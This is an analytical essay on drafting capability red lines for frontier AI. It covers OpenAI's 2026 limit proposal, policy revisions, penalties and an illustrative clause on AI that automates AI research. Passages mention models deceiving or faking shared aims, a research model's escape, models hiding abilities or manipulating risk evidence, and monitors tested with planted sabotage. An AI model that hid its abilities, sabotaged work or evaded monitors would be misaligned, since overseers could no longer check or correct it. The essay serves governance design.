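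The sample of four measures is small, and they are closer to two independent decisions than four. Zhang and colleagues describe the text of New York's law as nearly identical to California's, and Illinois's law is also similar.

Cost is the obvious explanation, since a required pause could be enormously expensive and companies would lobby against it. Another is that capabilities are hard to measure. Lawmakers use exact numbers when these are easy to check. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a set amount of computing power. A test of whether a model can coach a novice is much harder to put into law, and may be out of date before the law takes effect.

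China's rules suggest that lawmakers will accept a demanding condition for release when it targets harms they already police. Since 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, which is stricter than anything in the American laws. But the assessment mainly covers content, discrimination and individual rights, which Chinese regulators had more experience judging than whether a model could help someone make weapons.

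Some governments also oppose new rules for reasons that a better test would not remove. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House announced a voluntary accord with them on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

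So demanding triggers are rare in law, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to cost, because the missing triggers would be both expensive and hard to test. One current proposal could help separate these two explanations. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a 60-to-90-day pause before a company may use a new AI model to develop the next. The pause would be expensive, but an inspector with access to the company could check the dates. If Congress rejects the proposal, difficulty of measurement is unlikely to be the main reason.

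When two sides' forecasts leave too little to trade, a drafter can also bring in a separate issue that one side cares about. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act depended on such a bargain. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wanted a bill that would override state AI laws and needed a Democrat to support it. Representative Lori Trahan agreed after months of negotiation, motivated partly by the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos could do in cybersecurity, according to LawAI, which studies AI law. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that they introduced the part on frontier oversight as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing the draft. It had not become law by early December.

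### OpenAI's proposal as a draft agreement

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would tie the first threshold to people's ability to keep track of their models' behaviour.

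The table divides the proposal into the parts of a red line.

| Part | What OpenAI proposes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A series of thresholds, set relative to human ability | Where the first one lies |
| Test | Perplexity, as a shared measure of progress | What score would show that people can no longer monitor a model |
| Mitigation | Adequate safeguards before passing each threshold | Which safeguards, and what counts as adequate |
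| Decider | Nobody named | Who checks and who rules |
| Consequence of failure | Nothing specified | What happens to a developer that breaks the rules |

It also has no timetable, and it leaves out most of the other terms a contract would need. But it settles two points that the parties often argue about. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it applies to the whole industry, so a careful company would not have to stop alone.

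A sceptic could quite easily accept the principle of a limit above human ability, because someone who expects AI to stay below that level for decades would expect the limit to require nothing in that time. They would also welcome a rule that can be loosened. But they should object to the burden of proof if the first limit is close to what today's models can do, because they could be unable to release a harmless model while they argued about the safeguards.

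The concerned party could accept the burden of proof and the first threshold, and could hold OpenAI to its statement that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. Their main worry should be how the limits could loosen. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that limits could rise as human capabilities grow. If "human" includes people working with AI, every better model makes people more capable and so raises the limit on the next one. An agreement should therefore compare models with people working without AI, or with a group whose abilities the parties measured on a fixed date.

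Monitoring is a promising place to start because the parties can test it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Testers could plant attempts at sabotage in a model's work and count how many the developer's monitors catch. If the monitors caught all of 100 attempts, they could still be missing up to about 3 percent of similar ones, at 95 percent confidence. If they caught all of 300, that figure would fall to about 1 percent. The sceptic would get a clear target and a safeguard that also catches ordinary mistakes. The concerned party would still worry that a capable model could hide its sabotage better than the testers hide theirs.

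The agreement would also need to specify what happens if this test and perplexity give conflicting results. Under the simplest rule, perplexity would determine when to repeat the monitoring test, and only the test result would determine whether development can continue.

### The response from rivals and governments

OpenAI's chief scientist had already called for shared limits a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The heads of rival companies have mostly supported some kind of limit without adopting OpenAI's. They had done something similar in September, when Amodei first called for a slower pace and Altman agreed within hours. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed at the time that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

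On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. The lack of such a power is the largest gap in OpenAI's proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the companies had already disagreed about this in June, when OpenAI suggested an evaluator that could not block a release and Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse one.

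The same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither statement commits a company to a particular limit. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer offered to work with OpenAI but argued against relying on perplexity.

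David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. Sacks's objection applies more strongly to paperwork required of every developer than to a capability line, which would require nothing more of most weak models after a cheap first test. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates say small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards.

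By early December no government had adopted OpenAI's limits. VandeHei and Allen report no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal.

### Changing the line without losing it

Any red line that lasts will need amending. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to July 2026, or about one revision every four months. Some of these changes corrected mistakes. The other party needs a way to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens the red line, and companies have often made that difficult.

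Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's policies. xAI's draft of February 2025 said the company would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the final version, in August, said it "may" do so. The final version also dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for AI research partly by a doubling of the pace of progress in 2020–2024, but replaced this with a comparison to unspecified "historical rates". It also began to allow the release of a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond that of competitors' models.

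Stelling and colleagues found no change logs or clear explanations for these revisions, though the companies may have had good reasons for them. Anthropic explained at length why it removed its promise to pause from version 3.0, so critics could at least respond to its argument.

An agreement could require that explanation and make it harder to loosen a line than to tighten it:

> The developer may tighten the line immediately. Any change that loosens it requires the consent of both parties, 90 days' public notice, written reasons and a copy that marks every alteration. A change counts as loosening if any model from the past two years that crossed the old line would not have crossed the new one, or if nobody can tell.

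The last sentence stops a developer from presenting a weaker test as a technical update. Under it, DeepMind's change would have counted as loosening, because nobody can calculate twice an unspecified rate. The sentence also lets the parties routinely replace a benchmark that is no longer useful, by running the old and new tests on the same recent models and comparing the results.

A sceptic could reasonably fear that such a rule would make mistakes permanent. If a line turns out to catch harmless models, the concerned party could refuse to change it. Knowing this, the sceptic might agree only to a very weak line. The parties therefore also need a scheduled review at which the rule for loosening does not apply.

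At a yearly review, for example, each side could submit the wording it wants for the next year. If they can't agree, the panel would have to choose one of the two texts without altering it. Each side would then have a reason to propose moderate wording, because an extreme text would probably lose. The old line should stay in force until the panel rules, and the panel should have a deadline. The concerned party would risk losing a protection it values in return for the sceptic signing a stronger line at the start.

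### Lines that people might have drawn in 2020

Some critics of the industry argue that developers should honour the commitments they would have made years ago. In 2020, for example, a company might have promised to pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this, or come close enough that people argue about whether they have. The critics say companies should therefore act as though they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right mitigations and the companies have put them in place.

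The argument is right that people get used to each new capability, and that a behaviour that once seemed a clear reason to stop can become an item in a test report. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director had a related concern when Anthropic replaced its old thresholds. The director feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the risk rises gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Many people in 2020 would probably have called the escape of OpenAI's research model in September 2026 a reason to stop, and OpenAI did pause training.

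The main reply is that some old lines were badly drawn. People once treated particular tests as signs of general ability, and models later passed them without having that ability. A line against any deception could apply to a weak model that gives a false answer in an artificial test. Nobody signed the 2020 commitment, so critics can choose imaginary lines that models have since crossed and forget the ones that models haven't crossed.

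That reply works if the company never made the promise, but a company that dropped a promise it did make still has to explain why. A good explanation would show what was wrong with the line, for instance that a model passed the test but lacked the dangerous ability when experts examined it directly. Pointing out that a model crossed the line and nothing terrible happened is much weaker, because even if crossing it created a 5 percent chance of disaster each year, there would be a 95 percent chance of getting through the first year without one.

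The parties can create their own record for the retroactive test. When they sign, each could tell the panel in writing which developments over the next two years it would consider a reason to stop, and which would persuade it that the line was too strict. At each review, any party that wanted to change the line would have to explain where its position differed from its original statement. It could legitimately change its mind, but it would have to say what it had learned since signing.

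### Checking and punishing

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic arranged roughly annual outside reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were adequate. A reviewer could confirm that the company had run a test on time without asking whether the test could detect the danger. The concerned party needs both checks, while a sceptic may worry that reviews of adequacy would let a reviewer replace the agreed trigger with a personal opinion. The agreement could let reviewers report inadequate tests but leave the panel to decide whether to change them.

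Reviewers also need to see what happens between tests. Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could notice, for example, that staff were internally using a model the company had not yet tested. But evaluators who cannot publish depend on the company to act on what they find, and none of the twelve policies that SaferAI scored guaranteed evaluators the right to publish their conclusions. An agreement should guarantee that right and have someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions.

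The state laws' fines are small compared with the money at stake in the decisions they are meant to influence. If a month's delay costs a developer $500 million, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine equals about an hour and a half of delay. If an inspector would catch a violation half the time, a fine would have to exceed $1 billion before a developer that cared only about money would accept the delay. Reputation and the risk of lawsuits add to the real penalty, but a drafter can't count on them to make up a difference that large.

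Blocking a release is often more effective because it removes the profit from breaking the rule. But it has no effect on a developer that has already published its weights, or one that uses the model only internally and hides it. The parties would still need a large deposit or a penalty based on revenue for those cases.

A sceptic is unlikely to accept a billion-dollar penalty for misjudging a vague threshold, and shouldn't have to. The heaviest penalties could be reserved for actions the developer clearly controls, such as hiding a result, skipping a required test or releasing a model after the panel has ruled against it. A developer that made an honest mistake in the grey zone would only have to apply the mitigation. It would then risk more by concealing a bad result than by reporting it.

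## A worked draft: a line on AI that automates AI research

This section drafts a red line on AI that automates AI research, as the two parties from the earlier arithmetic might negotiate it. The clause is an illustration, and nobody has adopted it. The sceptic, a developer, sees a 5 percent chance that the capability is present and values the mitigation at 30 if it is. The concerned party sees a 60 percent chance and values the mitigation at 100 if the capability is present. The mitigation costs each of them 10.

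### What each side would write first

The concerned party might open with this:

> The developer must stop training new models once AI does a substantial part of its research. It may resume only when it can prove that people will stay in control of the results.

The sceptic objects that this would stop work at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026. But code is a poor measure of research progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but says the real productivity gain is unclear. Kwa, a METR researcher, used that figure to estimate how much the research had sped up, and others at METR disagreed with the estimate.

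The sceptic's own first draft asks for very little:

> The developer will consider further safeguards if a model it has released can replace its entire research staff.

The concerned party objects to "consider" because it commits the developer to nothing, and to "released" because it leaves out models that companies use only internally. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models like this for internal use.

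The larger problem is that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it replaces the researchers. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing this possibility. Cotra estimates that a company's algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for its overall progress to double without extra computing power. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. All of this could happen under the sceptic's draft without the developer being required to act.

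### The clause they reach

Field and colleagues also asked researchers what evidence would change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times, demonstrations such as a new algorithm five times, and a large productivity gain three times. Because no single kind of evidence would persuade everyone, the parties agree on three different tests.

> **Illustrative clause: AI that automates AI research**
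>
> **1. Purpose.** This clause is meant to ensure that people can still understand, check and stop AI development if AI begins to accelerate it dramatically.
>
> **2. Indicators.**
> - *Pace:* Over the past 12 months, the developer's best scores on the index in the annex rose at least 1.5 times as fast as they did from April 2024 to September 2025.
> - *Solved problems:* The developer's best model finds the cause of at least 75 percent of the problems in a sealed set that the developer's staff have already solved.
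> - *New research:* Working alone, the model achieves at least half the gains of a training technique that people have recently devised and not yet published.
>
> **3. Test conditions.** An outside laboratory that both parties accept tests all the developer's models every three months, including those used only internally. Each model gets the tools and computing budget that the developer's own researchers would give it. The developer's AI may not score the results. If the developer prevents a test, the indicator it measures counts as met.
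>
> **4. Panel.** Each party appoints one member, and both agree on the chair before they sign. The panel sees everything that the developer's own risk team sees. It must meet if either party presents new evidence, or if the developer tells its board, its investors or a regulator that AI may soon double its pace of progress. Within 30 days, it must decide whether it is more likely than not that the pace has at least doubled and that AI caused most of the increase. If it misses the deadline, the chair decides alone.
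>
> **5. Responses.**
> - If one indicator is met, the developer must spend 180 days recording and monitoring everything its AI agents do to develop new models.
> - If two indicators are met, or the panel rules that the pace has doubled, the developer may not use a more capable model for AI research until the panel accepts its written case that the model will not sabotage safety work or escape control. An outside auditor must also confirm that criminals could not steal the model's weights.
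> - If the panel rejects the case, or a model escapes, the developer must stop training more capable models for 60 days, and the panel may renew this pause.
>
> **6. Review.** The parties review the tests every December. Both must consent to any change that loosens the line. If the developer has never met two indicators at once by December 2028, testing becomes yearly.

The written case comes from METR's template, which requires one before a company uses such a model, even internally. The template also requires security against state hackers' top-priority operations, which the concerned party wanted too. The sceptic refused because, as Karnofsky found at Anthropic, a company might have to pause for years to achieve that level of security. The concerned party settled for security against criminals, so the clause does little to stop a foreign government from stealing the model.

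Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a precedent for the panel's access. The company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

### Why two tests out of three

Suppose each test gives a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless models and misses 15 percent of dangerous ones. These rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for tests like these. If the tests err independently, the chance that at least two of them give a false alarm is

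3 × (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.028

The rule misses a dangerous model if at least two tests miss it, and the chance of that is

3 × (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.061

So the full safeguards would apply by mistake to 2.8 percent of harmless models, and fail to apply to about 6.1 percent of dangerous ones. With the acceptance formula from earlier, the rule is worth

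concerned party: 0.60 × 0.939 × 90 − 0.40 × 0.028 × 10 = 50.6

sceptic: 0.05 × 0.939 × 20 − 0.95 × 0.028 × 10 = 0.67

The table compares this with other ways of using the tests.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Concerned party | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single test | 10% | 15% | 45.5 | −0.10 |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.3% | 52.7 | −1.58 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 6.1% | 50.6 | 0.67 |
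| All three | 0.1% | 38.6% | 33.2 | 0.60 |

The sceptic rejects a rule triggered by a single test, but both parties prefer a rule that requires two of the three tests to having no rule. The concerned party even slightly prefers it to mitigating at once, which was worth 50. The sceptic does no better by insisting on all three tests, because the extra misses outweigh the false alarms avoided.

The sceptic should also be willing to comply when two tests fire. That result would raise the sceptic's probability that the capability is present from 5 percent to about 64 percent. The mitigation would then be worth about 19, above its cost of 10.

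These figures exclude the monitoring that a single indicator triggers. Suppose it costs 1 and prevents half the harm, like the interim safeguard in the earlier example. It would apply by mistake to about 24 percent of harmless models. Including the monitoring lowers the sceptic's gain to 0.48 and raises the concerned party's to 52.2, so both would still sign.

### If the tests make the same mistakes

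The gain depends on the tests going wrong for different reasons. If the sealed problems and the unpublished technique both leaked into a model's training data, two indicators could both give a false alarm. A model that hides its abilities could cause all three to miss them. Anthropic's policy warns that, at this level of capability, AI may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments and could manipulate key evidence. The clause therefore doesn't let the developer's AI score the results.

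In the extreme case, all three tests always err together and are no better than one. False alarms return to 10 percent and misses to 15 percent, and the sceptic, back at −0.10, refuses to sign.

The tests' errors are probably neither fully independent nor fully shared. Suppose the tests err together for half of all models and independently for the rest. The clause is then worth 0.29 to the sceptic and 48.1 to the concerned party. The sceptic would gain from the clause until the tests erred together for about 87 percent of models, but the concerned party would go back to preferring immediate mitigation at only about 12 percent. Before signing, the parties should therefore run all three tests on a range of older models and check whether the surprising results occur on the same models.

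### The outcome each side would most regret

The parties can now try to break the clause, starting by asking each other which outcome they would most regret having signed up to.

The concerned party would most regret it if AI took over the research and the tests showed this only months later. The pace indicator is slow. If the rate of progress suddenly doubled, its 12-month average would take six months to reach 1.5 times the old rate. Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had in the past identified an acceleration only afterwards. Under section 4, a developer's own forecast therefore leads to a hearing without waiting for the index.

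The clause still has a gap, because staff could use a new model for up to three months before the next round of tests. Anthropic already has a partial remedy. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it reviews a model before wide internal use, and first tried out its strongest internal model in places with better controls. The parties copy this by adding a sentence to section 3:

> Until the laboratory has tested a new model, the developer may use it only where its monitoring is strongest.

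The sceptic would most regret obeying a false alarm while a rival that never signed took the lead. The clause doesn't address rivals, so the parties add the 90-day suspension drafted earlier, which takes effect only after the panel finds that a rival is releasing an equally capable model without the safeguard.

### Replaying 2025 and 2026

The next check is to ask when the clause would have taken effect if the parties had signed it at the start of 2025. The answer is approximate, because nobody ran exactly these tests, and the parties could not have known then which baseline to choose.

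| Date | Evidence about Anthropic | Indicators met | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Progress sped up, probably for reasons other than AI | None | Nothing |
| August 2026 | Its best model found the cause of 62.8% of solved research problems; its private estimate of the acceleration was just below 2 | Probably pace | Monitoring |
| Late September 2026 | It estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 | Pace | Monitoring |
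| 2 November 2026 | It told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold | Pace | A panel ruling by 2 December |

The indicator for new research would not have fired, because in October the best AI attempt to match a recent human technique achieved 15 percent of the technique's gains, well short of half.

So the clause would have required monitoring from about August or September 2026, but the full safeguards only if the panel had ruled for them. METR's central estimate was about double, so the panel would have been close to evenly split on whether a doubling was more likely than not.

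The hearing might also have come sooner. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration below double. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company conceded that the acceleration might already have passed that mark. Under the clause, the panel would have seen the private version, and the concerned party's appointee could have pressed for a hearing about three months earlier.

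The replay also shows how much depends on the annex. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Including those models in the index would have kept the pace indicator just below its threshold. The baseline matters as much. Progress on Epoch AI's index had already sped up in April 2024, so comparing with earlier years could have triggered the indicator before AI was doing much research.

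Another test might have fired too early to be useful. On one fixed optimisation task, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve about a fourfold speed-up. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one by April 2026. A trigger set at human performance on that task would have fired between those dates, whether or not research as a whole had accelerated.

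Staff surveys would not have been a good substitute. METR thought the survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that appeared later.

A drafter writing in December 2026 already knows these results and could choose thresholds to suit one side. If the threshold for solved problems had been 60 percent instead of 75, Anthropic would probably have met two indicators in August, and the full safeguards would have applied. The concerned party has a reason to suggest 60 and the sceptic 75. They could avoid some of this argument by agreeing on the threshold before the laboratory assembles a new set of problems, when neither knows how today's models will score on it.

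### The cheapest way around it

Next, someone should play a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards while keeping to the wording. The obvious trick is to keep the best model private. This would have worked in 2026 under a clause that covered only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a single jump. The draft clause also covers internal models, so the developer has to find another way around it.

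A developer could build a model that is good at research and little else. Anthropic's strongest internal model in August was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, about a month's progress. But it found the cause of 62.8 percent of the solved research problems, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic gave the model few general skills because it didn't need them. Anthropic may not have been trying to avoid a threshold, but a developer that was could use the same approach to keep the pace indicator low. The clause would then apply the full safeguards only if the model met both of the other indicators or the panel intervened.

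A developer could also divide the work among several specialised models, none of which meets an indicator alone. The clause refers to the developer's "best model", so this would probably evade the red line. The parties should change the wording to "the strongest combination of models and tools that the developer's researchers use".

A developer could also stay below the line by changing the problem set. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This is sensible for comparing new models, but it makes every score lower than it would be on the full range of research problems. A developer that removed solved problems again with each new model might never reach 75 percent, so the parties add that nobody may remove a problem because a model has solved it.

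Obstructing a test would be easier still. If a test that wasn't run counted as not met, both of the remaining tests would have to be met, and misses would rise from 6 percent to about 28 percent. Under section 3, a blocked test counts as met, so the developer gains nothing by delaying it.

The easiest method is to change the rule. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. A sceptic could take this as a reason to trust judgement over rules, but relying on a company's judgement gives the concerned party no protection if that judgement is wrong, so section 6 requires both sides to consent to loosening the line.

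### Reversing the forecasts

Finally, each side should imagine holding the other's forecast while keeping its own values. The concerned party would then give the capability a 5 percent chance, and the sceptic would give it 60 percent.

| | Concerned party at 5% | Sceptic at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The concerned party's first draft | −5 | 8 |
| The sceptic's first draft | 0 | 0 |
| The agreed clause, two tests of three | 4.0 | 11.2 |

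The first row treats the concerned party's draft as equivalent to immediate mitigation, because AI already does a substantial part of the research. The second row treats the sceptic's draft as equivalent to having no rule, because it only calls for the developer to consider safeguards. After the swap, neither author would choose their own draft, but both would still sign the agreed clause.

This matters because forecasts can change quickly, as those of the *AI 2027* group did in November. Each party should also read the terms that the arithmetic leaves out as if it held the other's forecast. A sceptic who expects the trigger never to fire may agree to a renewable 60-day pause without much thought. If the sceptic imagined a 60 percent chance of facing the pause, they would probably ask who can renew it, how often, and on what evidence. The concerned party, imagining that the capability is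 probably absent, might care more about how the monitoring ends.

### A checklist for someone else's line

A reader can use the same questions to judge any capability red line. A single warning sign may have a good explanation, but the reader should ask for it.

| What to check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| The disagreement | One side says that no test result would change what it does | A capability trigger cannot settle this dispute |
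| The trigger | "Significant" or "substantial", with no comparison | Each side will read the line its own way |
| The baseline | "Historical rates", with no dates | Nobody can work out whether the line has been crossed |
| The tests | They share data, methods or scorers | They may all fail together |
| The models covered | Only "released" models, or one model at a time | The developer can cross the line in private or split up the work |
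| Missing results | A test that nobody ran counts as a pass | The developer gains by obstructing tests |
| Unclear results | The text mentions only passing and failing | The parties will argue over the burden of proof with a model waiting |
| The decider | No named person or body, or no deadline | The developer decides by default, or nobody does |
| The mitigation | The developer cannot say what it would cost or how long it would take | The developer will be tempted to find that the trigger has not fired |
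| The end date | Safeguards last "until the model is safe" | The sceptic may never be able to satisfy the condition |
| Rivals | No mention of them, or an exit that the developer can use alone | The developer will abandon the line under pressure |
| Changes | One side can loosen the line by itself | The line may move just before a model crosses it |
| Penalties | Breaking the rule costs less than a day's delay | Obeying the rule is the more expensive choice |
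| The past | The line would have fired years ago, or nobody can tell | The trigger is too sensitive, or too vague to test |
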